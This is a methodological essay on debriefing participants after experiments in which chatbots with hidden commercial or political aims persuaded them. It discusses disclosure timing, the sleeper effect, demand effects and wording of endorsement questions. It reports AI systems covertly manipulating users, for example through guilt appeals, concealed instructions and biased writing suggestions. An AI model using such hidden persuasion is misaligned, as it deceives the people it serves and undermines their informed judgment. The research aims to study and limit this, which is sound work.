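The AI's training goal is the safest thing to disclose in a debrief, because researchers know it for certain and it applies to every participant. It also gives people a reason to doubt what they heard, since the system would have sent the most persuasive draft whether or not it was true. But it doesn't tell them which tactics the AI used on them. One participant may have heard only sound facts, while another heard appeals to guilt. If both say the method was unacceptable, they are rejecting the way the company built the chatbot, and researchers can't tell from their answers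 what they think of guilt as a tactic.

A standard list of tactics is easy to give to everyone, but it may not match what happened in anyone's conversation. Akbulut and colleagues debriefed participants with a video, a text and a compulsory comprehension quiz. A standard format like this suits facts that are the same for everyone, such as that the investment funds in the study were fictional. If people are told only that the chatbot "may have" used certain tactics, they have to guess whether it used them on them, and a person who remembers no flattery could reasonably decide that the list doesn't apply to them. Giving the frequency is more honest: "The chatbot used guilt in about three of every ten replies in this study. We haven't checked your conversation."

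Notes on the person's own transcript give them the most to judge. Participants in DISARM's preliminary study paid most attention to short labels directly under a message and wanted to see the exact words each label referred to. One said the labels made sense of a feeling that the chatbot "was trying to push me, but I didn't know how". Participants rarely used a separate panel that listed every tactic, and described the amount of information as overwhelming. They were 12 volunteers from the researchers' own networks and saw the labels during the conversation, so a debrief should use this format only after a pilot. The main experiment tested the labels, explanations and summary together, so it can't show which of them people need.

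An annotated transcript can itself be one-sided if it marks only the bad parts. DISARM's summary began with the share of replies that had used a tactic, and a debrief should do the same, so that people don't take one appeal to guilt in eight replies as typical of the conversation. The interviewers in the preliminary study also went back to messages from before the first label and asked whether those messages read differently now. This question is useful in a debrief because it invites people to reconsider replies that no one has labeled for them.

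Showing participants a neutral answer is the best way to reveal what the AI left out. An early version of DISARM had a button that showed how an assistant without the hidden incentive might have replied. In the shopping study, the original catalog descriptions could serve the same purpose. But a neutral answer, like a correction, can act as a second argument even if its author only meant to inform, so people with different views on heating should check it for balance before participants see it.

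For a factual belief, researchers should show the neutral answer after the endorsement questions, as they should with a correction. For a preference, they may have to show it before at least some of those questions, because people need to look at the alternatives again before answering. Researchers can ask the endorsement questions once after the annotated transcript and again after the neutral answer, and report both results.

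## Choosing when to disclose and when to ask

Researchers can give people the same facts about an AI before the conversation, during it or afterwards. Suppose Hanna reads, before her first message, that a company selling heat pumps wrote the chatbot's instructions. When the chatbot quotes the 3.5 figure, she can ask for a source, look the figure up or ignore it. If she only learns this in a debrief, she has already accepted the figure, done the sum and gone from 40% to 73%. She then has to work out which of her thoughts depended on the figure and undo them.

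| When people learn about the AI | What they can do with the information | What their next rating shows |
|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | Question or discount each argument as it comes | How far the AI moves people who know what it is doing |
| During it, as with DISARM's labels | Discount later arguments and rethink earlier ones | A mixture of resistance and reconsideration |
| After it | Reconsider a belief they have already formed | How much of a completed change they keep |

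Only a debrief lets people rate a change that has already happened. If a warning keeps Hanna at 45%, researchers learn that knowing about the seller would have protected her, but she has almost no change to accept or reject.

### Why a late disclosure has more to undo

People who are warned about a chatbot's instructions seem to argue back more. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, participants who had read the instructions beforehand reported more counterarguing than those who saw only the AI label, by 0.49 points on a seven-point scale. They were not significantly angrier, and they wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no label (3.4 versus 3.0), so they didn't resist by leaving early. Participants were asked about counterarguing after the second attitude rating, so we can't tell from their answers whether counterarguing caused the smaller shift in attitudes.

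People who learn how reliable a source is only after reading its claim may never apply that information to what they already believe. In *The continued influence effect and situation models*, Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026) had 435 people read an invented news report about a waterworks that shut down because of dead fish. One man in the report accused a drug company of dumping toxic waste, and another later said there was no evidence for this. Each man was either a journalist with a history of accurate reporting or a blogger with a history of misleading claims. Half the participants learned which each man was just before reading his statement. The others learned this only after reading the statement and answering nine questions about the event.

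Everyone rated the accusation again 45 minutes later. Participants who had known from the start that the accuser was a journalist agreed with him more than those who had known he was a blogger. Among participants who learned his occupation late, it made no detectable difference to agreement, although they too rated the blogger as much less credible. Hey and colleagues explain that people build a mental picture of an event as they read, and later information about the source doesn't automatically change that picture.

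A debrief has a better chance of changing a belief than learning about the source did in this study. Nobody asked these participants to reconsider the accusation, and the researchers had them wait 45 minutes so that any immediate effect of learning about the source could fade. Some participants may also have forgotten which man said what. But the result suggests that if a debrief only describes the source, people may think less of the source and still reason from what it told them.

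### End-of-life forms with the answers already marked

The clearest comparison of early and late disclosure comes from research on defaults. In *Warning*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) asked university alumni and newspaper readers, with an average age of about 50, to complete a hypothetical advance directive online. An advance directive is a document stating what medical care a person wants if they become too ill to say. The paper gives the number of participants as both 758 and 1,027.

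Every form came with answers already marked. Some people, chosen at random, got a form that favored comfort, which meant declining treatments such as a feeding tube or a ventilator, and the others got one that favored living as long as possible. They could change any answer or leave the decision to someone else. Half learned about the marked answers before they began, and half after they had finished. The disclosure explained that other people had received the opposite form, so nobody had reason to treat the marked answers as advice. Everyone then answered the same questions again on a blank form.

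The table shows how often people chose comfort, averaged over five treatments:

| | Comfort already marked | Longer life already marked | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told afterwards: first form | 46.9% | 30.2% | 16.7 |
| Told afterwards: blank form | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11.0 |
| Told beforehand: first form | 50.7% | 41.2% | 9.5 |
| Told beforehand: blank form | 53.8% | 45.4% | 8.4 |

Among people who learned about the defaults afterwards, about two-thirds of the gap remained (11.0 of 16.7 points). But the disclosure may not have caused the whole 5.7-point drop, because the second form also had no marked answers. No group chose again without having learned about the defaults, so the experiment can't separate the two causes. The people told beforehand are only a rough comparison. They learned nothing new between the forms, and their gap shrank by only 1.1 points, but they had already had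 a chance to resist the default on the first form.

The two-thirds figure also depends on which answer we count. If we count how often people chose to receive the treatments, the gap among those told afterwards fell from 17.4 points to 14.8, so 85% of it remained. The two figures differ because some people left the decision to someone else.

On the blank form, the gap was 2.6 points larger among people who had learned late. With roughly 200 to 250 people in each of the four groups, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that early disclosure works better than late disclosure, but better evidence that a default can still influence people after it is disclosed.

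Participants were also asked for their overall goal, and the marked answers had no clear effect on this choice. More than three-quarters chose comfort whichever form they got, probably because they already had firm views.

Loewenstein and colleagues suggest three explanations for why people might have repeated their first choices. The marked answer may have led them to think of reasons for it, they may not have bothered to think again, or they may have wanted to be consistent. Someone who has weighed the reasons may accept the choice, but repeating it without thinking again isn't endorsement. The repeated answer looks the same in all three cases, so researchers need to ask for reasons here too.

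### A debrief by telephone

Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues, in *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals* (2013), ran a similar test with real directives. They recruited 132 patients with incurable lung and chest diseases. A third got a form with comfort already marked, a third got one with longer life already marked, and a third got an unmarked form. Among patients who completed their forms, 77% of those given the comfort form chose comfort as their overall goal, compared with 61% of those given the unmarked form and 43% of those given the longer-life form.

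One of the researchers then telephoned the 95 patients who had returned a form, explained how the forms differed, read their choices back and asked whether they wanted to change anything. Only two reconsidered. One changed only who would make decisions for him, and the other never sent back a new form. Two months later, average satisfaction was above 4.5 out of 5 in all three groups.

Halpern and colleagues conclude that the patients were content with the guidance and had no deep-seated preferences. The figure of 2 in 95 is weaker support for this than it seems, because most of the 95 had no change to reject. The differences between the groups suggest that a marked answer changed the overall goal of about one in six patients who got one, roughly 10 people. If a quarter of such patients would object, there would still be about a 6% chance that a group of 10 included no one who objected. Changing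 an answer also took effort, since a valid form needed two witnesses or a notary, and a seriously ill person may not want to reopen the subject with a researcher on the phone.

Patients also knew from the consent form that chance would decide which type of directive they got. Learning that a chatbot has been acting on a salesman's behalf is much more surprising, so the low rate of objection may not carry over to a persuasion dialogue.

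### Suggestions that people write into their own essays

Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested both a warning and a debrief in their research on AI writing suggestions, published in *Science Advances* and described in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026). Across two studies, 2,582 people wrote short essays, some with an assistant that suggested phrases of about 24 words as they typed.

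In the first study, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing, some with an AI assistant whose suggestions favored it. Those who used the assistant ended up favoring testing more than those who wrote alone, by almost half a point on a five-point scale. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions. A third group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing and shifted less.

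The second study, with 1,097 people, covered the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers had measured opinions weeks earlier, so participants were less likely to remember their first answers. Some people read a warning about the assistant's bias before writing, and others got a debrief straight afterwards. Neither reduced the shift in opinion. Participants were split across several conditions, so the study could have missed a small reduction, but it doesn't support the idea that a short disclosure is enough.

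Most people who saw the biased suggestions called them reasonable and balanced, and most denied that the assistant had influenced them. This is a problem for a debrief because people who don't think their view has moved won't see anything to reconsider, however well they understand what the AI was doing. Researchers could show them their first and second ratings, although this might push them to defend the second or return to the first.

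### Warnings before a persuasive conversation

Warnings worked better in two recent experiments on political conversations. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure roughly halved the shift, and so did the much vaguer warning that Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*.

The two studies had 3,208 American participants. The general warning told people that AI models can have motives beyond giving accurate information, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasize one side of an issue. In the second study, some people also learned which side the AI would argue. Across both studies, the warnings reduced the change in attitudes by 48.1% (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%). The AI usually argued against people's starting views, so some ratings would have drifted towards the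 middle even without persuasion. A warning can't prevent that drift, so the true reduction in persuasion may be larger.

Naming the AI's side in the warning added little to its effect. The general warning reduced the shift by 3.23 points compared with no warning, and the specific one reduced it by 3.50. But the estimates are uncertain enough that either could have been about 3 points better than the other.

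| Experiment | What people learned beforehand | Subject | Effect on the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The AI's aim, stance and instructions, including the order to hide its aim | 60 British policy issues | Fell from 13.1 to 6.3 points |
| Orchinik and Rand | AI can have motives to persuade and may select its evidence | Housing and 15 other political questions | Fell by 48% |
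| *Just the Facts* | The AI would try to change their mind | A conspiracy theory they believed | Fell from 10.9 to 9.1 points, not a significant difference |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues, as Dolan reports | The writing suggestions were biased | Four political topics | No reduction |

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement may be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the warning in *Just the Facts* includes a reduction of more than half. But the analysis gives a 97% or higher probability that at least half of the effect survived, so a reduction as large as the one in the political experiments is unlikely.

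The warnings also gave people different reasons for doubt. *Just the Facts* told participants the AI's goal, whereas Orchinik and Rand also told theirs that the AI might be leaving out information.

A one-sided case also leaves out more on some subjects than on others. Orchinik and Rand point out that their political questions have reasonably good arguments on both sides, so a warned participant who hears only the case for denser housing has good reason to suspect there is also a case against it. Someone who hears the evidence against a false conspiracy theory misses much less.

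Neither explanation fits the writing assistant, because its topics were political and the warning mentioned bias. The most obvious difference is that participants were writing the arguments themselves. A warned person can treat the AI as an opponent in a conversation, but when they write an essay with it, the AI's point becomes part of what they are saying. According to Dolan, Williams-Ceci suggests that people may have adjusted their attitudes to match what they had written, inferred their attitudes from it, or had the biased arguments more readily in mind. This is consistent with the firefighter study, in which students kept more of a discredited belief after writing an explanation for it. To test whether writing explains the difference, researchers would have to give the same warning about the same topic to people who write with an AI and people who talk to one.

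These results don't show how well a debrief would work after a persuasion dialogue. A warning can halve the shift because people argue back during the conversation, and a debrief comes too late for that. Adding a group that gets the disclosure beforehand still helps interpret the debriefed group's answers. Suppose people without a warning move 12 points and keep 10 of them after the debrief, while warned people move only 4. The AI's case is much less convincing to people who get the disclosure first, so some of the 10 points may be belief perseverance. If warned people also move 10 points, the arguments can persuade people who know their source. But warned people may dismiss sound arguments along with weak ones.

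Researchers also need to check that they haven't warned everyone by accident. In Orchinik and Rand's second study, a general warning worked about as well as a specific one, so a consent form saying that "the AI may be biased or try to persuade you" could shrink the shift the study is meant to measure. The form can truthfully say that some details will come at the end, and the debrief can then explain the AI's behavior.

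### The sleeper effect

The answer can also depend on how long after the debrief researchers ask. In the sleeper effect, a message that people discounted at first becomes more persuasive over time. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) combined earlier experiments in which people received a message along with a reason to discount it, such as an unreliable source. Persuasion rose over time when both the arguments and the reason to discount them made a strong first impression. It rose more when people were able or motivated to think about the message, and when the reason to discount it came after the message.

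The usual explanation is that people gradually stop connecting the message with the reason to doubt it. Hanna might remember the figure of 3.5 but forget that it came from a seller's chatbot. A debrief after a persuasion dialogue meets all the conditions that favor the effect, because the person thinks about strong arguments before hearing a strong reason to distrust them.

Warning people first may not avoid the problem. Grady, Ditto and Loftus (2021), in *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, note that Kumkale and Albarracín found no significant sleeper effect when the reason for doubt came before the message, but Grady and colleagues' own experiment was less encouraging. Participants rated 15 headlines, three of which the researchers had invented, and learned that these three were false before, while or after reading them. At the end of the session, everyone read a reminder that the headlines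 marked as false were made up.

At first, the early warning lowered party supporters' belief in false headlines that favored their side by 1.28 points on a five-point scale, compared with people who hadn't yet seen a warning. Two weeks later, 418 participants completed a second survey that showed the headlines without warnings. Those who had seen the early warning no longer differed significantly from those who had learned the truth after rating the headline. On average, participants judged 1.36 of the three invented headlines to be true. Every group had received some kind of warning, so the experiment couldn't measure how much higher belief would have been without one.

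Ordinary forgetting may explain much of this. In *You don't have to tell a story!* (2020), corrections of false information also had less effect after a delay. Memory test scores fell from 0.81 when tested immediately to 0.62 after the delay.

Debriefs don't always wear off, though. Greene and Murphy's debrief still seemed to work a week later, perhaps because it gave people a correct fact to remember in place of each false story. Grady and colleagues told people only that the headline was false. But the studies also differed in their topics and delays, so this explanation is a guess.

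### What a delayed answer measures

Suppose Hanna's rating is 40 before the conversation, 73 after it, 45 after the debrief and 62 two weeks later. Her retained share is 0.15 on the day of the debrief and 0.67 at the follow-up. She may have come to accept the chatbot's influence in those two weeks, but there are other possible explanations for the increase. She may have forgotten the debrief, or she may remember it but no longer connect it with the chatbot's figure. She may also have asked an engineer, who confirmed the figure.

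To tell these apart, researchers should ask for her rating before they mention the debrief, because mentioning it would remind her of it. They can then ask what she remembers about the chatbot and whether she has looked into heat pumps since. After that, they repeat the main facts of the debrief and ask for another rating, along with the endorsement questions. If her rating drops back to 46, she had forgotten her reason for doubt and doesn't accept the belief when she remembers that reason. If her rating stays at 62 because of what the engineer told her, she has a reason for the belief that doesn't depend on the chatbot.

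| When researchers ask | What the answer shows |
|---|---|
| Right after the debrief | Whether the person accepts the change while the facts are fresh |
| One or two weeks later, before a reminder | How much influence remains once the person is no longer thinking about the debrief |
| Immediately after a reminder in the same session | Whether the person accepts their present belief when they have the facts in mind again |

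The rating taken before the reminder measures lasting influence and shouldn't count as an endorsement, since the person may not have the debrief in mind. This rating matters most to anyone worried about harm, because people will usually act on the belief without a researcher there to remind them where it came from.

Researchers should ask the endorsement questions on the day of the debrief even if they plan a follow-up, because some participants won't come back. About a fifth of Grady and colleagues' participants didn't return after two weeks. If people who resent the deception are more likely to drop out, acceptance will appear to rise even though nobody has changed their mind. Researchers can check for this by comparing the first-day answers of participants who returned with the answers of those who didn't.

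## Wording the question and limiting demand effects

Suppose Hanna reads the debrief and then sees the question "Do you still agree now that you know you were manipulated?" She can easily see which answer would make her look sensible. If she clicks "no", the researcher can't tell whether she has stopped trusting the 3.5 figure or just doesn't want to seem like someone who falls for a sales pitch.

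### Pressures on the answer

At least five pressures can move an answer away from what the person really thinks, and they don't all push the same way:

| Pressure | What the person might think | Effect on belief endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasing the researcher | "They want to hear that I've seen through it." | Usually lowers it, because the debrief has just exposed the AI |
| Condemning manipulation | "I can't approve of anything that came from that." | Lowers it, and probably lowers method endorsement more |
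| Defending one's independence | "It didn't influence me. I'd have thought so anyway." | Raises it |
| Staying consistent | "I said 73 ten minutes ago." | Raises it |
| Agreeing with whatever is asked | "Yes, I suppose so." | Raises it for "Do you accept this view?" and lowers it for "Have you changed your mind?" |

People can also resist a view to show their independence. In the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 15.5% of those who had read the chatbot's instructions used a phrase such as "not convinced" or "I doubt" while chatting, compared with 7.1% of those who saw no label. Some had presumably spotted weak arguments, while others may have wanted to show that they couldn't be swayed. After a debrief, people who want to show this might drop a belief they have good reasons to keep.

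### How large demand effects are in ordinary surveys

The psychologist Martin Orne drew attention to the first of these pressures in 1962. *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (Mummolo and Peterson, 2018) summarizes his argument that participants try to be "good subjects". They use clues from the recruitment notice, the study materials and the researchers themselves to work out what the researchers expect, and then do it. The result is a demand effect. Orne was criticizing laboratory experiments, in which participants often deal with a researcher in person.

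Mummolo and Peterson tested whether the same thing happens in online surveys by telling some people the hypothesis. They repeated five well-known experiments in surveys of more than 12,000 people. In one, participants chose between news items from outlets such as Fox News and MSNBC. Some first read that the researchers expected people to prefer outlets friendly to their own party, some read the opposite prediction, and some read neither. The researchers then calculated how much this information changed the result:

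demand effect = (treatment − control, when people know the hypothesis) − (treatment − control, when they don't)

Knowing the hypothesis did not make people more likely to confirm it. Mummolo and Peterson then offered some participants an extra $0.25 for answers that supported the hypothesis. The bonus increased the effect by 14 percentage points in one experiment with workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay. So some people can produce a demand effect when paid to, but the bonus made no detectable difference in samples from a survey company.

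One explanation is that many participants never took in the hypothesis. When Mummolo and Peterson asked people to pick the hypothesis from a list, 33% of those who hadn't read it chose correctly. In the first survey, stating it outright raised that share by only 14 to 19 percentage points. The blog post *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) discusses a similar objection by the researcher Gaurav Sood, that demand effects look small because participants are inattentive.

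In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019) deliberately signaled to people which way to respond and measured how much their responses changed. About 19,000 people did one of 11 standard tasks from economics, such as dividing money with a stranger. A weak signal told them that the researchers expected participants who saw these instructions to give more than they normally would, or less. A strong signal began "You will do us a favor if you". If the study's own unintended hints are weaker than the signals, the average answer people would have given without any hints lies between the averages under the two opposite signals.

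The bounds were 0.13 standard deviations apart on average for the weak signals and 0.6 for the strong ones. In the main group of *Just the Facts*, belief ratings after the conversation had a standard deviation of 24.6 points. With that spread, the gap between the bounds would be about 3 points for the weak signals and about 15 for the strong ones. A 3-point gap matters little when the AI has moved people by 12 points, but a 15-point gap is larger than the whole shift.

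Later studies also found little effect. *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference* (Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an "ill-intentioned" researcher could use strong signals to hide or reverse four classic results. It found no evidence of this in a laboratory or on two online platforms. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* bases its conclusion on 2,254 participants. A review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, concludes that good design is normally enough and that bounding works well when doubts remain.

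Costello and colleagues cite evidence of this kind to argue that demand effects don't explain their results. They add that the AI raised people's belief in conspiracy theories but had little effect on their willingness to post in favor of them, whereas a wish to please the researchers should have raised both. This is a reasonable defense of the second belief rating, which participants gave before they learned of the deception, but it doesn't cover the third, which they gave after the debrief.

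### Whether the results carry over to a debrief

A debrief differs from the experiments by Mummolo and Peterson and by de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth in several ways that could make demand effects larger. For example, neither team asked people a question right after admitting it had deceived them.

The expected answer is easier to guess after a debrief than in most survey experiments, where each person sees one version of the material and would have to work out what the other versions looked like. Once debriefed, Hanna knows what the chatbot was trying to do and that the researchers disapprove of it, or at least think she should know about it.

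Demand effects are also less likely to cancel out in an endorsement rate than in a comparison between two groups. Mummolo and Peterson measured whether knowing the hypothesis changed the difference between two groups. If a hint raises both groups' answers by 5 points, that difference stays the same. An endorsement rate is a single percentage, so if 5 people in 100 reject a belief only to please the researcher, the rate is 5 points too low.

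Comprehension checks may make people more aware of what the researcher seems to want, because the checks require closer attention. In one of de Quidt and colleagues' samples, about 65% of participants failed an attention check, and those who passed responded significantly more to the researchers' signals.

A debrief about manipulation also invites moral judgment. Mummolo and Peterson treat the wish to give a respectable answer as separate from demand effects, and their experiments weren't designed to measure it. A participant who doesn't care about helping the researcher may still not want to approve of a chatbot that used guilt to sell heating.

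People who have just learned of a deception may also be less willing to help the researcher. Mummolo and Peterson mention earlier work on "negativistic subjects", who do the opposite of what they think a researcher wants. So we don't know the direction or size of the total demand effect after a debrief. The published figures suggest that a carefully worded question could be affected only slightly, but they can't establish that a particular debrief question is safe.

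### Rewriting a poor question

Hanna's question has several faults, which are easier to see if we fix them one at a time.

> Do you still agree now that you know you were manipulated?

Like "Do you still accept the change?", this question could be about either the belief or the method, so the researcher should name the belief:

> Do you still agree that a heat pump would cost you less to run than your gas boiler, now that you know you were manipulated?

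"You were manipulated" gives the researcher's verdict before participants have given theirs. It also tells them that the chatbot succeeded. Someone who thinks it didn't influence them may answer "yes" mainly to dispute that. A fact from the debrief is better than a verdict:

> Do you still agree that a heat pump would cost you less to run than your gas boiler, now that you know a company that sells heat pumps wrote the chatbot's instructions?

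Mentioning a fact in a question can change the answer, even when the fact is true. *An Unclear Gap* (Roush and Sood, 2026) showed people small falls in unemployment and inflation and asked whether things had got better, stayed about the same or got worse. The question mentioned either President Obama, a Democrat, or the Republican Congress. On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated the same figures 5 to 10 points lower when the question mentioned the party they opposed. Mentioning the heat pump company in the question could likewise lower endorsement more than the debrief alone would.

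Hanna has just read about the company and passed a check on it, so the question doesn't need to repeat it. "Now that you know" can go as well, because it suggests that the information ought to change her answer:

> Taking into account everything you know, do you still agree that a heat pump would cost you less to run than your gas boiler?

"Still" reminds her that she agreed earlier. She may then repeat her answer to be consistent, or take the word as a hint that she should have changed her mind. "Do you agree" also makes it slightly easier to say yes. Naming both possible answers removes that advantage:

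> Given everything you know, do you accept or reject the view that a heat pump would cost you less to run than your gas boiler?

The answer options should be balanced too, with equally strong wording on each side:

- Definitely accept it
- Probably accept it
- Neither accept nor reject it
- Probably reject it
- Definitely reject it
- I can't tell

Half of the participants, chosen at random, should see the "reject" options first, in case people favor whatever is at the top.

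The middle option and "I can't tell" mean different things. Someone who has compared the costs and found them about equal can choose the middle option. Marta, who thought of her reason about insulation only because of the chatbot, may not know whether she would believe it otherwise. Without "I can't tell", she would have to guess, and the researcher would count her guess as an informed judgment.

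Some people will choose "I can't tell" to avoid thinking, so researchers should ask everyone who chooses it what makes it hard to say. They should also report the "I can't tell" answers separately, because leaving them out changes the acceptance rate. If 50 people out of 100 accept the view, 30 reject it and 20 can't tell, the acceptance rate is 50% with those 20 people included and 62.5% without them.

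The question about the method needs similar changes, except that it has to mention what the AI did, because that is what people are judging:

> How acceptable or unacceptable was it for the chatbot to recommend heat pumps without telling you who wrote its instructions?

Asking people how much they agree that the chatbot's conduct "was wrong" would be worse, because people who tend to agree with any statement would count as critics of the chatbot.

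Neutral questions can't make up for a debrief that has already told participants how to judge the conversation. In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, for example, participants read that the agent's tactics were manipulative just before they rated its advice again. The debrief could instead describe what happened: "The chatbot had instructions to make you feel guilty about keeping your boiler." Researchers who consider this manipulative can tell participants so after the ratings, and participants can then also give an affirmation like the one Clayton and colleagues required.

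### The order of the questions and who asks them

Researchers should ask about the belief before they ask about the chatbot's method. If Owen has just called the chatbot's conduct unacceptable, he may feel inconsistent accepting what it told him, even though he checked the sum himself. Researchers should also wait until he has said whether he accepts the belief before asking what his view rests on, because asking for his reasons can prompt him to reconsider.

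Smith and colleagues partly followed this order. After learning the agent's hidden incentive, participants rated its advice again, then said whether the news had changed their opinion, and then judged whether the incentive was morally wrong. Because the moral question came last, it couldn't affect the other answers. But someone who had just lowered their ratings of the advice on five scales would have found it awkward to say that their opinion hadn't changed.

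Changing the order doesn't always matter. In most versions of the first experiment in *Just the Facts*, people described their evidence for a conspiracy theory before rating their belief in it. In one version, they gave the rating first, and their belief later fell by 10.3 points, compared with 10.9 in the main group. After adjustment, the 95% interval for the difference ran from 4.9 points less persuasion to 3.4 points more. The experiment could have missed a difference of several points, and the rating was taken before the conversation and any debrief. Researchers who are unsure can ask half of the participants about the method first and compare the answers.

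Participants also rate the belief three times, which may encourage them to repeat their earlier answers. Mummolo and Peterson mention one study that saved a key question for its final survey so that participants wouldn't feel pressure to answer consistently. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston later found little sign of such problems and recommended asking the same question before and after a treatment whenever possible. But *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* points out that their conclusion rests on six experiments, all with convenience samples of fairly experienced survey-takers.

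A study of retained share has to repeat the rating. But researchers can hide people's earlier answers, show the slider without a starting position so that nobody can leave it where it was, and put other questions between the ratings.

The apparent identity of the questioner probably matters most when people can see or hear them. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth reviewed five earlier laboratory studies in which participants could share money. Four varied how anonymous the participants were, and one, in Sierra Leone, varied whether a white foreigner was present. These changes altered giving by about 21% on average. The researcher's identity may matter less on a screen. Mummolo and Peterson cite a study in which changing the researcher's apparent race and gender on a consent form had no discernible effect.

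People find it hard to complain when a researcher explains the deception over the phone and then asks whether they mind, so it is better for them to answer alone on a screen. The chatbot that persuaded them shouldn't ask the questions, because they may want to be polite to it. Neither should a chatbot that has just corrected what the first one said, because they may want to agree with it.

The survey should also say that payment doesn't depend on the answers. Workers on Mechanical Turk need a good approval record to get more work, which gives them a reason to look for the answer the researcher wants. One or two sentences are enough: "People answer these questions in different ways. You will receive the same payment whatever you choose."

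### Testing two wordings against each other

The most direct way to test whether wording matters is to randomly split the sample in half and give each half a different version of the question. Suppose 800 people talk to the heat pump chatbot and read the same debrief. Afterwards, 400 get a neutral question and 400 get one that mentions manipulation. In this invented example, 62% endorse their belief when asked the neutral question and 48% when the question mentions manipulation.

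The gap is 14 percentage points. Its standard error depends on the two percentages and the size of each group:

standard error = √(0.62 × 0.38 / 400 + 0.48 × 0.52 / 400) = 0.035, or 3.5 points

95% interval = 14 ± 1.96 × 3.5, or about 7 to 21 points

The loaded wording in the example shifts the result more than twice as far as debriefs themselves did in two studies, and the low end of its interval is above both studies' estimates. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, the debrief lowered the share of shoppers who kept their book by about 5 percentage points in the groups where a chatbot had tried to persuade them. Among shoppers who used an ordinary search page, the drop was only 1.2 points and not statistically significant. Clayton and colleagues estimated an effect of 5.9 points for a standard debrief about COVID-19, also not significant. These studies measured very different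 things, so 5 or 6 points is only a rough guide to the typical effect.

A loaded question could make a debrief seem much more effective than it is. Suppose 67% of people would endorse the belief without reading a debrief. The debrief would appear to lower endorsement by 5 points with the neutral question and by 19 with the loaded one. The researcher's choice of words would account for 14 of those 19 points.

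The test shows that the wording matters but not which answer is closer to what people think. The word "manipulated" may have made some participants take seriously a fact they had skimmed over. If the extra people who reject the belief under the loaded wording say it is because they no longer trust the 3.5 figure, the question may have made them think again. If their only reason is that the chatbot behaved badly, they are probably condemning the method.

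A small test can miss an important difference between wordings. With 400 people per wording, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 10 points. For the same chance of detecting a 5-point difference, which would be as large as a typical debrief effect, they would need almost 1,600 people per wording. If a smaller test finds no significant difference, researchers should report the confidence interval and not conclude that the wordings are interchangeable.

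### Bounding what remains

The debrief may hint at an answer even if the question that follows is neutral. To find out how much this could matter, researchers can use de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth's method and add two groups of 400. Just before the neutral question, one group reads, "We expect that people who see this page will keep the view they formed in the conversation." The other group reads the same sentence with "give up" in place of "keep".

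Both statements can be honest, because each is a prediction about the people who read it. Honesty matters more than usual here because the researchers have just admitted to one deception and shouldn't follow it with another.

Suppose 66% of the first group and 57% of the second endorse the belief. If the debrief's hint is weaker than these statements, the rate without a demand effect lies between 57% and 66%. Allowing for sampling error at both ends widens the range to about 52% to 71%. The 62% from the neutral question is a reasonable estimate, but the claim that most people endorse the belief is fairly safe only because the whole range is above half.

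Telling participants that they were deceived may push them toward an answer more strongly than the "we expect" wording does, and then the true rate could lie outside the bounds. Researchers who suspect this can use the "do us a favor" wording, though the range will be wider.

The method also assumes that people who respond to a signal mostly go along with it. Suppose that 100 people are told that the researchers expect them to keep their view, and 10 switch to accepting it while 8 switch to rejecting it out of annoyance. The acceptance rate rises by only 2 points, so demand seems to have had almost no effect, even though 18 people changed their answers. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth found that people mostly complied in their experiments, but their participants hadn't just learned that the researchers had misled them.

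They also suggest a version that needs far fewer participants, in which the same people answer a question twice, the second time with a signal. This version shows who complies with the signal and who does the opposite. After a debrief, though, people may stick to their first answer to look consistent, which would make the bounds too narrow. Separate groups are safer if the researchers can recruit enough people.

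Whichever version they use, researchers can end the survey by asking participants what result they think the researchers want to find, as de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth did. If many more people answer "that we reject the chatbot's view" after the loaded wording than after the neutral one, they probably took a hint from the loaded wording. The researchers shouldn't use this question to exclude people, because some participants will assume that their own answer was the one the researchers wanted.

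## Adding a choice that costs something

Participants can easily say they reject a belief just to please the researchers, but they are less likely to give up something they want for that reason. A study can therefore offer people a choice with a real consequence, once before the debrief and again afterwards, and count how many change their choice. Smith and colleagues asked people how far they planned to act on the agent's advice, but nobody had to act on it.

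### When ratings and choices disagree

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some discussed it with another participant, and the rest decided without advice. People rated the AI's advice far more convincing than a human's (d = 0.91). But average donations were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The advisers weren't told to push for a particular amount, and when they suggested one, the AI and the humans suggested almost the same amount. A researcher with only the ratings would still have expected the AI to influence donations much more.

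In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask British adults to sign real petitions. In the second of two experiments, the conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. How much a version of the conversation changed attitudes was not significantly correlated with how many signatures it won (correlations of 0.05 and 0.18 in the two experiments). With only 15 versions in one experiment and eight in the other, the experiments could have missed a modest link. But attitudes moved mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, while signing rose mainly among people who did, so a signature can come from someone whose opinion the AI hardly changed.

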